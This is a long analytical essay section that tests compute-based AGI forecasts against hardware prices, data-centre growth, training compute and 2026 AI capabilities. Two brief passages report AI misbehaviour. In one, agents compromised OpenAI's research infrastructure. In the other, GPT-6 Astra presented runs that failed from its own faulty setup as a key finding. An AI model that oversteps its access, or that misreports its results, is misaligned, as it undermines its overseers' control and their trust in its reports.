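Yudkowsky had rejected the whole method in 2021 in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters could graph the available computing power but had almost no information about the other two. He thought studying the brain could not supply that information, because machines use computation so differently from brains. He compared the method to a forecast nobody makes, that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with the 20 watts a brain uses.

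Yudkowsky also thought that estimates based on biology would be predictably too high. Knowledge is rarely lost, so the computing power needed to build a mind should keep falling. Cotra had allowed for this by assuming that the requirement would halve every two to three years, but Yudkowsky doubted that a steady rate could describe the discovery of new methods. Applied to the past, that rate implied that researchers in 2006 were only about 50 times less efficient than those of 2021. If so, techniques from before deep learning should have been able to match any result that deep learning had produced by 2021 with 50 times the computing power, which he did not believe.

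Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's chief executive, replied in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that Yudkowsky had misread the forecast's purpose. Karnofsky saw it as a rough limit on how long AI would take. If training a very large network would work, AI should arrive by the time someone can afford to do it, and sooner if anyone finds a cheaper way. Cotra had made the same point and had not assumed that deep learning would be the method. In response to the comparison with energy, Karnofsky said he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI had improved steadily as machines used more power and had begun to recognise images and speech as their power use approached the brain's. He thought computation had roughly this kind of record.

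His defence supports the method better than the date. AI arriving in 2030 would not show that an upper limit of 2052 was wrong. But Cotra treated her result as a rough central estimate, and Karnofsky's own median was about 2060, later than hers. Both had noticed reasons to expect AI sooner but offset them with a general caution about dramatic forecasts, which pushed their dates in the wrong direction.

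Yudkowsky was right that the estimate was too late, but partly for a reason that has not held up. He suspected that a network of GPT-3's design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level, and he expected researchers to reach AGI by some other route. Alexander found no such change by 2026. Larger training runs had kept producing better models in a fairly predictable way. The main surprise came in 2024, when models began to use more computation while working on an answer, and the length of the tasks they could complete started to grow faster. Yudkowsky had, however, written that if AGI came as early as 2025, it might come by a route that some researchers already knew.

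Later forecasters still use computing power but rely less on comparisons with the brain. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces the method from Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to run a brain, to Cotra's estimate of the computing power needed to train one, and then to models in which AI speeds up its own development. The group says it now prefers to estimate what is needed from existing systems, starting with how much AI speeds up the work of software engineers at AI companies and extending that trend. It forecasts when there will be an "automated coder", a system so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In early 2026, the group reported that one of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median forecast for this from late 2029 to mid-2028.

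### Hardware against research labour

Shulman defended the emphasis on hardware in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay. He attributed progress in AI to more computing power, more research and the passage of time. Computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude, while human labour in AI research had grown by only a few. He concluded that hardware explained more of the progress, especially if one also credits it with software that researchers could develop only because they had fast machines. He thought forecasters should use all three inputs but give the most attention to computing power, because it had changed the most.

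Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of AI alignment, objected that a constant amount of research does not mean constant knowledge, since a thousand researchers would keep making discoveries over ten years even if nobody joined them. She also asked whether old methods could match new ones if they had more computing power, and whether ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that followed simple scripts, could compete with GPT-3 on any machine.

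Mark Xu, another commenter, suggested that each algorithm benefits from extra computing power only up to a point. In his view, new algorithms matter mainly because they can use computing power that would be wasted on old ones, so old and new algorithms perform about equally well on small machines. He thought progress looks smooth because researchers find a suitable algorithm soon after the hardware for it becomes available. Kosoy asked why the relation between computing power and performance should stay the same across very different algorithms, which Xu had assumed but not explained.

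Shulman pointed to evidence that could separate the two causes, including experiments that run old and new programs on old and new machines. Paul Christiano, one of Cotra's technical advisers, had commissioned one for chess that compared Fritz, the 1995 computer chess world champion, with Stockfish 8, a much later program. He avoided the newest versions of Stockfish, which include neural networks, because he wanted to measure only the computation used during play, not during development.

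With Stockfish's algorithms, a competitor could have won in 1995 on about one-fiftieth of the champion's computing budget. With modern hardware and the old algorithms, the budget could have been well over 1,000 times smaller. A factor of 50 is between five and six doublings and a factor of 1,000 is about ten, so by this measure hardware contributed at least twice as much as software. Over about twenty years, better software halved the computing needed every three and a half years, which is slower than Cotra assumed for AI.

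Christiano had asked what it would take to match the chess champion of 1995. He saw that software looks far more important if the target is instead a program from 2015, because the old algorithms could hardly reach that level with any realistic amount of computing power. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, explained that with a fixed algorithm, each equal gain in a chess program's playing strength takes a larger multiple of computing power than the last. If other tasks work the same way, a fast fall in the price of computing does not show that hardware is responsible for most of the improvement.

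Researchers also use computers to find better algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models this by having spending on computing also produce algorithmic progress. Training compute and the length of tasks AI can complete both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and in their model this means the two growth rates must be proportional. If so, slower growth in computing would also slow algorithmic progress, and Shulman would be right to credit hardware with some of the progress in software. But the link is an assumption of the model, and two steady trends over the same six years are not enough to establish which one drives the other.

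### Missing knowledge

The chess results give some support to McCarthy and Minsky, who thought that AI lacked knowledge rather than hardware. More computing power alone could not have raised a program using the methods of 1995 to the playing strength of 2015, and the later methods would have been useful on the older machines. The 44-fold saving in image classification also shows that a task can need much less computation than its first solution used. But both examples fall well short of showing that a 1970s computer could think like a person. Nobody has written a program that would make one do so, though that does not prove it is impossible.

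Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves replied to Kurzweil in their 2011 article *The Singularity Isn't Near*. They accepted that hardware might keep improving but argued that software as capable as a person would require a deep scientific understanding of the mind. They expected this understanding to become harder to gain as scientists went further into the brain's details, an effect they called the "complexity brake". They thought that people at the end of the century would still be wondering whether the singularity was near.

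Their argument is weakest in assuming that understanding has to come first. Cotra expected training to produce software that nobody knew how to write, so she could estimate when AI would arrive without predicting a breakthrough in neuroscience. Alexander's conclusion that most of the improvement since 2020 came from giant data centres supports her side. Better algorithms contributed too, but researchers found them without first working out how the brain thinks.

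## How far hardware grew, set against the forecasts

Premise 3 of the argument from computing power was that affordable machines double in speed every T years. Over the past decade, the computing power a dollar buys has doubled about every 1.7 years, which is slower than Moravec and Kurzweil expected but slightly faster than the two-year doubling in Moore's law. The largest AI machines have recently doubled in speed about three times as often, mainly because companies have spent far more on them.

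### What counts as an operation

An operation on long numbers takes more circuitry and energy than one on short numbers, so the number format matters when comparing machines. Supercomputer rankings use 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 decimal digits. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, but AI programs work well with numbers this coarse. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, most of the largest training runs use 8-bit numbers, so the group measures data centres by their 8-bit speed. Its unit is the "H100-equivalent", named after an Nvidia chip that can perform 1.979 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second.

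This figure is a theoretical peak from the chip's data sheet, whereas the scores in supercomputer rankings come from running a test program. Most estimates of the brain's computing power don't specify a number format. Bostrom allowed only five bits of information per nerve signal, so 8-bit arithmetic seems a fair comparison, but it is also the comparison most favourable to the machines.

### Speed per dollar and per watt

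To compare chips that use different number formats, Epoch AI multiplies the number of operations by the length of the numbers in bits. By this measure, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10^12 at the end of 2025, after adjusting for inflation. Growth was about 49 percent a year, with a plausible range of 36 to 66 percent. Most of the improvement came after mid-2024, when buyers switched to a new generation of Nvidia chips.

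A longer comparison gives a similar rate. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, is about 200 times as powerful as the P100 of 2016 and costs 5.5 times as much, so a dollar buys about 37 times more computing power. Over those nine years, doubling every two years would have given a factor of 23, Moravec's slower pace of doubling every eighteen months a factor of 64, and his faster pace of doubling every year a factor of 512.

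Energy efficiency has improved faster than Krauss assumed. He used a doubling time of three years, but Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) puts it at two years for leading AI chips. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10^12 16-bit operations per second for each watt, so running at 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's preferred figure for the brain, takes about 700 watts. The graphics cards of 2015 needed 40,000 watts for the same speed.

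Sandberg calculated that the 10 terawatts in Krauss's argument would have powered about 4 × 10^20 operations per second at the efficiency of the average computer in 2015. In November 2026 the largest known AI data centre was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* rates it at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or 3 × 10^21 8-bit operations per second, and Epoch AI estimates its power capacity at about 946 megawatts. Colossus 2 is therefore seven times as fast as the machine Krauss's figure implied, on about a ten-thousandth of the power. At Krauss's pace, that gain in efficiency would have taken 49 years instead of 11.

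Much of the difference comes from Krauss's inefficient starting point. Measured from the Titan X card that Sandberg used, efficiency doubled seven times in 11 years. About two of those doublings came from replacing 32-bit numbers with 8-bit ones. The other five took an average of about 2.2 years each, close to the two-year doubling time that Epoch AI found.

### When machines reached each estimate

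The table compares four estimates of the brain's computing power with the machines that reached them. Each price is for enough AI chips to reach the estimated speed when running at their peak 8-bit rate, based on the average price in late 2025.

| Estimate (operations per second) | When its author expected machines to reach it | Price in chips, end of 2025 | Did $1,000 of chip reach it? | When the largest machine or AI cluster reached it |
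|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (Moravec) | $1,000 computer in the 2020s | $570 | Yes, around the start of 2025 (8-bit peak) | 2005: Blue Gene/L (64-bit LINPACK) |
| 2 × 10^16 (Kurzweil) | Supercomputer by 2010, $1,000 computer between 2020 and 2023 | $114,000 | No | 2013: Tianhe-2 (64-bit LINPACK) |
| 10^21 (Dettmers) | Supercomputer in 2037, 2053 or 2078, with 2078 his preferred date | $5.7 billion | No | March 2026: New Carlisle AI data centre (8-bit peak); no supercomputer yet |
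| 10^26 (Hameroff) | No date given | $570 trillion | No | Not reached |

The AI chips delivered worldwide by late 2025 were equivalent to about 15 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. Together, they could perform about 3 × 10^22 operations per second, roughly 1/3,000 of what Hameroff thought the brain does.

Kurzweil's forecast for supercomputers was about three years too early, and his forecast for $1,000 machines was much further off. At the end of 2025, enough chips to match his estimate of the brain's computing power still cost more than a hundred times the $1,000 he predicted. If prices keep falling at the recent rate, that much computing power will cost $1,000 in about 2037. These prices are for 8-bit calculations, so they already include much of the saving he expected from the simple calculations in neural networks.

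### Moravec's cheap machine

At Epoch AI's average prices, in 2025 dollars, the computing power that Moravec expected for $1,000 cost about $1,430 in early 2023 with 8-bit numbers and fell below $1,000 around the start of 2025. With 16-bit numbers, it still cost about $1,140 at the end of 2025. But consumer prices have roughly doubled since Moravec published his forecast in 1998, so his $1,000 equals about $2,000 in 2025 dollars. The computing power was therefore within his budget by early 2023 with 8-bit numbers and by the end of 2025 with 16-bit numbers.

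These prices cover only the chip and the card it sits on, while Moravec meant a complete computer. They are also averages for data-centre hardware, which is not sold in $1,000 units. An H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025 and had about 20 times the speed he asked for. AI chips reach their peak speed only when multiplying large matrices, whereas Moravec's figure came from robot-vision programs running on general-purpose processors. Someone who counted only general-purpose processors could reasonably say that the computer Moravec forecast had not yet arrived.

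Even so, Moravec's hardware forecast was good. He made it 25 years ahead, and prices reached his target in the middle of the decade he had named. But the computing power came from specialised chips, as Clemmensen had suggested, not the ordinary processors Moravec had in mind.

### Dettmers and the supercomputers

Dettmers reported that Tianhe-2 scored 0.58 petaFLOP/s in July 2013 on HPCG, his preferred test. The current leader, LineShine in Shenzhen, China, scores 22.00 petaFLOP/s, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). That is a 38-fold increase in 13 years, or a doubling about every 2.5 years.

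That rate falls between the two Dettmers considered most seriously, 1.8 years and three years. If it continued, a supercomputer would reach his figure for the brain in about 2065, between his dates of 2053 and 2078. His forecast was close for the machines he chose to measure.

Recent progress has been slower still. TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) ranks the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku third, with 16.00 petaFLOP/s, a score it set in 2020. The best result had been doubling about every eighteen months until then, but has risen by less than 40 percent since. This fits Dettmers's warning that memory and network connections would hold supercomputers back.

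LINPACK scores have grown a little faster. Tianhe-2 reached 33.9 petaFLOP/s in 2013 and LineShine reaches 2,198, a doubling every 2.2 years. LineShine's HPCG score is only 1 percent of its LINPACK score, so Dettmers had good reason to say that LINPACK overstates what a supercomputer can do in practice. Growth in LINPACK scores had also slowed before he wrote. The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* dates the slowdown to 2008 and links it to the end of Dennard scaling.

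AI data centres took a very different course. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the largest one has doubled every seven months since August 2024. On 23 March 2026, Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, reached 690,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.4 × 10^21 operations per second. It was the first single site to pass Dettmers's figure, 11 years after his post and 52 years before his preferred date.

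This comparison favours the data centres, because it compares their theoretical 8-bit peak with a measured 64-bit score. Dettmers would also object that even HPCG overstates how well supercomputers run deep learning, since he thought some would run it more slowly than a desktop computer.

The computation AI companies have carried out is a better check. The largest training run Epoch AI knew of in July 2026 was for Grok 4, a language model released in 2025, and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Even if that run had taken a whole year, it would have averaged 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s, about 700 times LineShine's HPCG score. AI clusters therefore do far more useful arithmetic than Dettmers's chosen test implies. But 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s is still only about a 70th of his figure for the brain. Colossus 2 would have to sustain just over a third of its peak speed to match that figure.

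Dettmers was wrong about hardware because he treated the supercomputer rankings as a guide to the machines AI researchers would use. The November 2026 list had only 27 new systems, the fewest ever. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, reported that AI data centres were taking the new hardware. Some of the recent slowdown in supercomputers may therefore be due to money going to AI data centres instead, and not only to the technical limits Dettmers described.

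### Why AI computing outgrew Moore's law

Part of the explanation is that chip designers built processors for neural networks. Most of the computation in a neural network is multiplying grids of numbers, and from 2017 Nvidia's data-centre chips had "tensor cores", circuits that multiply small grids in a single step. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman measured how quickly AI chips' speed on 16-bit numbers grew, and found that tensor cores and shorter number formats brought further gains. Halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles how many operations an AI chip can perform per second.

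Specialisation made individual chips much faster, but the faster chips also cost more. Speed rose 200-fold from the P100 to the GB300, doubling every 14 months on average. Speed per dollar doubled about every 21 months, not far from the pace of Moore's law.

Companies also linked many more chips together. Systems with over 10,000 AI chips were rare in 2019, and in 2024 the first Colossus had 200,000. Epoch AI researchers quoted in ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* found that the computing power of leading AI systems grew about 2.5-fold a year, with more chips and better chips each contributing a factor of 1.6. Dettmers had expected network connections to prevent such growth, but engineers can reduce the problem by giving each chip more work between exchanges of data, for instance by having it process more examples at a time.

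The compute used in training grew faster than the machines' computing power because training runs also lasted longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs.

Higher spending drove most of the growth in training compute. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them 3.5-fold a year. Compute therefore doubled about 2.3 times a year and spending about 1.8 times, so, roughly, higher spending accounts for nearly four-fifths of the growth and cheaper computing for the rest. Had spending stayed flat, training compute would have grown by only about 40 percent a year.

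Private companies supplied most of the growth in hardware. Epoch AI found that their share of the computing power in large AI systems rose from about 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, while the cost of the leading systems doubled every year. Moravec had kept the budget fixed at the price of a personal computer, and Dettmers had followed supercomputers, which governments mostly pay for. Neither accounted for a company deciding to spend ten or a hundred times more. Cotra included rising spending, which is one reason her forecast of physical computation held up better.

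### Carey's limit on spending

Spending can't grow faster than the economy forever. In July 2018, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, worked out how soon it would have to slow down. He started from an analysis by OpenAI, which found that the largest AI experiments had grown 300,000-fold in six years, from AlexNet to the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero. They were doubling in size every 3.5 months. His calculation went as follows:

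1. Computation per experiment was growing about tenfold a year, while its price fell tenfold only every four to twelve years. The cost of the largest experiment was therefore rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.
2. AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million, including preliminary experiments.
3. A large technology company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, about the annual research budget of Amazon or Google. Costs would reach that level in about 3.5 to 4.5 years, or by early 2023.
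4. The US government could spend at most $200 billion, or 1 percent of the country's annual output, which Carey took as the peak share spent on the Manhattan Project. Costs would get there in five to six years, or by about mid-2024.
5. If specialised chips made computing another thousand times cheaper, the trend could last three or four years longer. Its absolute limit was therefore about ten years.

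OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman had recently told a US House committee that he expected the trend to continue for the next five years on existing hardware technology. Carey was more cautious, estimating that private companies could not afford to sustain it that long.

The trend broke almost immediately. AlphaGo Zero took about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP to train by Carey's figures, and AlphaStar, two years later, took about 10^23. Growth then resumed at the slower rate of fivefold a year. Grok 4's training run used about 3,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero's, a level the old trend would have reached by early 2021. From 2017 to 2025, the record for training compute doubled about every eight months.

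Carey was right that the 3.5-month doubling could not last, but it ended before companies reached his $20 billion limit. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the most expensive training run as of July 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars, less than a twentieth of that limit. The estimate covers only energy and the share of the hardware's cost that the run used up, and it leaves out earlier experiments. Even if the full cost were several times higher, it would still be well below the limit.

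Total spending has come much closer to the sums Carey had in mind. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic is much smaller than Amazon or Google, yet at that rate it would spend nearly $40 billion in a year, about twice Carey's $20 billion limit for a single experiment. That money pays for many experiments and for serving customers, so it does not break his limit, but it suggests that $20 billion is a low estimate of what a company can raise. Epoch AI (2025) estimated that investment in AI data centres had reached about 1 percent of US output by the end of 2025, a scale of spending that Carey had thought only a government could manage.

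Carey also estimated when training runs would match the computation in a human childhood. He took a median estimate of 10^18 FLOP/s for a simulated brain and multiplied it by 18 years to get about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. On the old trend, training runs would have reached that size by early 2022. Grok 4 came close in 2025.

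## How much computing AI needed, set against the brain

Premise 2 of the argument from computing power was that AI worth worrying about needs a machine about as powerful as the brain. By 2026, this premise could be tested directly on large language models. Running one takes less than most estimates of the brain's computing power, but training one can take hundreds of times as much computation as a brain performs in 30 years.

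### Running a finished model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. For each token, it multiplies every parameter it uses by another number and adds the result to a running total. That is about 2 FLOP per parameter, so:

FLOP/s = 2 × parameters used per token × tokens per second

Mistral Large 4 is a good example because its size is public. The French company Mistral released the model's 1 trillion parameters, also called weights, in October 2026 (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026). If the model used all of them for every token and wrote 50 tokens a second, it would need 10^14 FLOP/s, which is Moravec's figure for the brain. But many models of this size use only some of their parameters for each token. If Mistral Large 4 used a tenth, it would need 10^13 FLOP/s, the bottom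 of the range that Carlsmith found plausible for the brain.

Fifty tokens a second is also much faster than anyone talks. A person speaks about 150 words a minute, or three to four tokens a second, and at that pace the model would need less than 10^12 FLOP/s.

The formula leaves out the computation a model uses to compare each new token with earlier ones, which grows as the text gets longer. It also leaves out the extra computation in models that pass each token through the same layers several times. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, calls OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra "lightly looped", which suggests that it works this way. Ten passes would raise the example from 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s.

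Memory is a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. One H100 chip can perform about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, 200 times what the example needs. But a trillion parameters of one byte each take up 1,000 gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80, so the model needs at least 13 chips. A company can use the spare speed to serve many customers at once, but someone who wanted the model for a single conversation would still have to pay for all that memory. A cheap machine of the kind Moravec imagined could therefore be fast enough for the model but have too little memory to hold it.

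### Long reasoning and teams of agents

A model that reasons for an hour before answering does far more computation than one that answers at once, but it doesn't need a faster machine. At 50 tokens a second, an hour of reasoning comes to 180,000 tokens, or about 3.6 × 10^16 FLOP for a model that uses 10^11 parameters for each token. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would do that much computation in about 36 seconds.

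Running many copies at once takes more computing speed. Companies now use models as agents, which work through a task on their own with tools such as a code editor. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported 3.1 eight-hour days of agent use in the company's research organisation for every day of human work. By October the average was 5.7 per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). At 10^13 FLOP/s each, one researcher's agents would need about 6 × 10^13 FLOP/s over a working day, still below Moravec's figure. But agents also read long files, and reading a token takes about as much computation as writing one. If they read ten tokens for every one they write, they would need about 6 × 10^14 FLOP/s, close to Carlsmith's preferred figure of 10^15.

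Spending gives a very loose upper limit on how much computing AI agents use. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some used up to $23,000. If the whole $2,400 had paid for chips at late-2025 prices, and those chips ran at peak speed for four years, it would have bought about 5 × 10^22 operations. A brain at 10^15 FLOP/s would need about 600 days to perform that many. The actual amount is far smaller, because list prices also cover electricity, buildings, idle chips and profit, and chips run well below peak speed when generating text. Even a thousandth of the upper limit would equal about 15 hours of a brain's work. One copy of a model uses less computing than most estimates for the brain, but a researcher's whole team of agents may use about as much as a brain or more.

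### Training a model

If the brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, it performs about 10^24 FLOP in 30 years. Grok 4's training run, the largest known, used about 500 times as much. Higher estimates of the brain's speed shrink that gap, and with the highest ones the brain's 30-year total exceeds the training run's.

| Estimate of the brain | FLOP/s | Example model's running compute (10^13 FLOP/s) as a share of it | Brain's total over 30 years (FLOP) | Grok 4's training run as a multiple of that total |
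|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10^14 | 1/10 | 10^23 | 5,000 |
| Carlsmith's preferred figure | 10^15 | 1/100 | 10^24 | 500 |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10^16 | 1/2,000 | 2 × 10^25 | 25 |
| Dettmers | 10^21 | 1/10^8 | 10^30 | 1/2,000 |
| Hameroff | 10^26 | 1/10^13 | 10^35 | 1/(2 × 10^8) |

Training Grok 4 took as much computation as one person's brain performs in about six days by Dettmers's estimate of the brain's computing power, or in five seconds by Hameroff's.

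Newer runs may be much larger. The Colossus 2 data centre would perform about 8 × 10^27 FLOP if it ran at a third of its peak speed for three months. That is about 8,000 times the computation in 30 years of brain activity, at Carlsmith's preferred figure.

Training takes so much computation partly because models need so many examples. Carlsmith notes that AlphaGo Zero played about five million games of Go against itself. A person who played eight one-hour games a day would need 1,700 years to play that many.

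However, a human lifetime is a harsh standard for judging AI training. Evolution had already shaped the newborn's brain, which Cotra estimated took about 10^41 FLOP. A language model also learns more languages and subjects than any one person, and its owner can copy it. Divided among ten million users, Grok 4's training comes to 5 × 10^19 FLOP each, which a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would perform in 14 hours.

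Training Grok 4 also took less computation than the median of any of Cotra's anchors, but those medians assume the algorithms of 2020. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, as Epoch AI estimates, matching that training run with 2020 algorithms would have taken about 10^29 FLOP. That is ten times the median of her lifetime anchor and about a hundredth of the median of her short-horizon anchor.

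### What AI could do in 2026

Premise 2 is about AI worth worrying about, which may not need every human ability. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and its model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture from 1859 limits how much the number of primes below a given number can differ from a standard estimate. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof checkers.

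Alpöge and Claude worked on the proof together. Alpöge steered the work, starting with an easier version of the problem and then moving to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a key suggestion near the end, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The proof is therefore better evidence of what an expert and a model can do together than of what a model can do alone. Even so, mathematicians working without AI had failed for 167 years to find one.

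OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up to the September report of the same name, examined how well agents handle the everyday work that the company's researchers give them. According to The Rundown AI's summary, agents working without human intervention finished an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Some of this improvement may have come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks to hand over.

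The agents' success varied widely with the type of work. Udinmwen reports that they completed 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. According to OpenAI's September report, people had intervened in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

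The same report gives a more direct reason to worry about these systems. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. For two weeks, it suspended one kind of training on the latest models it planned to release. In August, it restricted work on GPT-6 Astra after early evidence that the model might have hacking abilities that the company's safety rules define as "critical". These events support Scott LeGrand's claim to Dettmers that a program would need far less computing power than a human mind to become a dangerous computer virus.

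OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of their leading models, so outsiders cannot calculate exactly how much computing power they need to run. But one copy running at 50 tokens a second would need Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s only if it used 200 trillion parameters for every token, which is 200 times the total size of Mistral Large 4. Premise 2 could hold on Moravec's low estimate of the brain's computing power, which a large model might match. It is false on the higher estimates, which produced the most distant dates.

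### Why many people do not call it AGI

When GPT-6 Astra launched, Latent Space reported that OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman was saying AGI had arrived. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, was more cautious, calling Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's leading public model in November, "almost" AGI. He defined AGI as AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. This leaves out physical work, dealing with people, and most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. Even by this definition, he found important areas where the model fell well behind people.

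Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two best models met 65 percent of the requirements on average, but that everything they produced would still have needed revision or been rejected. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November and found that none met the staff standard on any task, including the two that led Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities.

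One mistake in the October tests came from a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other AI models. It allowed them too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A competent researcher would probably have noticed the faulty setup. Dettmers's strict definition of AGI rules out such silly mistakes, so he could fairly say that his forecast was still open.

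But "none on any task" slightly understates what the models can do. Epoch AI had removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt, and that work is now partly automated. If tasks are removed once a model can do them, models will keep failing the ones that remain.

AI also does poorly at original AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as useful as one from a recent paper they had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved 15 percent of that technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments. This early result is based on a single paper, but it fits the complaints OpenAI's researchers made about agents' judgment.

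Learning from little data is a more complicated case. People learn language from far fewer words than GPT-3 did, but they also take in a great deal of visual data. By Moravec's count, each eye reports ten million edges or movements per second, which adds up to more than 10^15 in a childhood. A model that learned slowly in training can also learn quickly afterwards. ARC-AGI-3, a test of exploring and solving unfamiliar environments, compares the number of actions that people and models need. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 99.9 percent and was more efficient than the human baseline on 96 percent of the levels. Models still lack a person's ability to learn a whole profession from a few years' experience.

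None of these results involves physical work. A robot has to react fast enough to catch a falling cup, and engineers have no record of what hands feel and do that is comparable in size to the trillions of words people have written. The amount of computing language models need is therefore weak evidence of how much a machine would need to work as a plumber or a nurse.

### Whether the missing abilities need more computing

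Defenders of high estimates of the brain's computing power can argue that these gaps are where the extra computation matters. Moravec thought that Kasparov might have used a thirtieth of his brainpower on chess, and that most human intelligence is unconscious. Mathematics and writing may likewise use a small part of the brain, with most of the rest devoted to sight, movement and everyday judgment. If those two tasks use 1 percent of the brain, and a model matches people at them with 10^13 FLOP/s, then the estimate for the whole brain would be 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's preferred figure.

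The same reasoning doesn't work for the 10^21 figure, because mathematics and writing would have to use only one part in 100 million of the brain's computing power, the share of about 860 neurons. Dettmers could reply that the brain uses far more than this for mathematics but does it inefficiently. In that case a machine can do the work with much less computation, and doesn't need to match the brain's computing power.

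Another possible defence is that models get their intelligence from people. They learn from text that billions of people have written, so 10^13 FLOP/s may be enough to reuse human thought but not to replace it. This has some merit, and the poor results at inventing training techniques fit it. But people also learn most of what they know from others, and nobody had written down a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for Claude to copy. That proof doesn't settle the matter, though, because Alpöge also had a part in it.

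Carlsmith's own caveats give the defenders some support. He warned that the experts he consulted may have leaned towards low estimates, and that a computer as fast as the brain would not imply equally capable AI anytime soon. If a model runs at the bottom of his range and still falls short of people, it may lack the right software or be too small, and its failures look the same in both cases.

Changing one of the two while holding the other fixed would help separate them. Mistral did something close to this before it released Large 4's weights. Stanciuc reports that three weeks of extra training raised the model's scores in coding and cyber defence, and such training normally leaves the number of parameters, and so the computation per token, unchanged. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, in about 40 minutes per task, while the earlier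 GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent in about 75 minutes. This second comparison is weaker, because a larger model on faster chips could also take less time.

If gains like these spread to judgment, original research and physical work while each copy still runs on less than 10^17 FLOP/s, the case for a requirement of 10^21 FLOP/s will fail. Its defenders would have a much stronger case if those abilities stalled for years despite better training and more data, and then improved again only when engineers gave each copy thousands or millions of times more computing power. Researchers could run a controlled version of that test by training models of very different sizes on the same data and measuring whether the weakest abilities depend on size much more than the others do.

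## Whether a distant date was a reason not to worry

People who accept every number in a compute-ceiling argument can still disagree about premise 5, the inference from "far off" to "too far off to worry about". Few of the forecasters who did the arithmetic made that inference in print.

### What the forecasters concluded

Krauss came closest to treating a distant date as a reason not to worry. He began his essay by saying he did not share most of the concerns about AI, and then gave his 120-year energy calculation. But most of the essay gives other reasons for his lack of concern. He argued that people keep control because they write the initial algorithms and create the conditions in which machines make decisions. He compared a machine to a partner, saying that people accept some loss of control while the benefits outweigh it and end the partnership if they don't. He urged particular caution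 only about military command, and even there he thought safeguards could make machine decisions no worse than human ones.

These reasons would be just as good or bad if the wait were 12 years instead of 120. Sandberg similarly wrote that much of Krauss's complacency came from his view of how trustworthy and sensible future AI would be.

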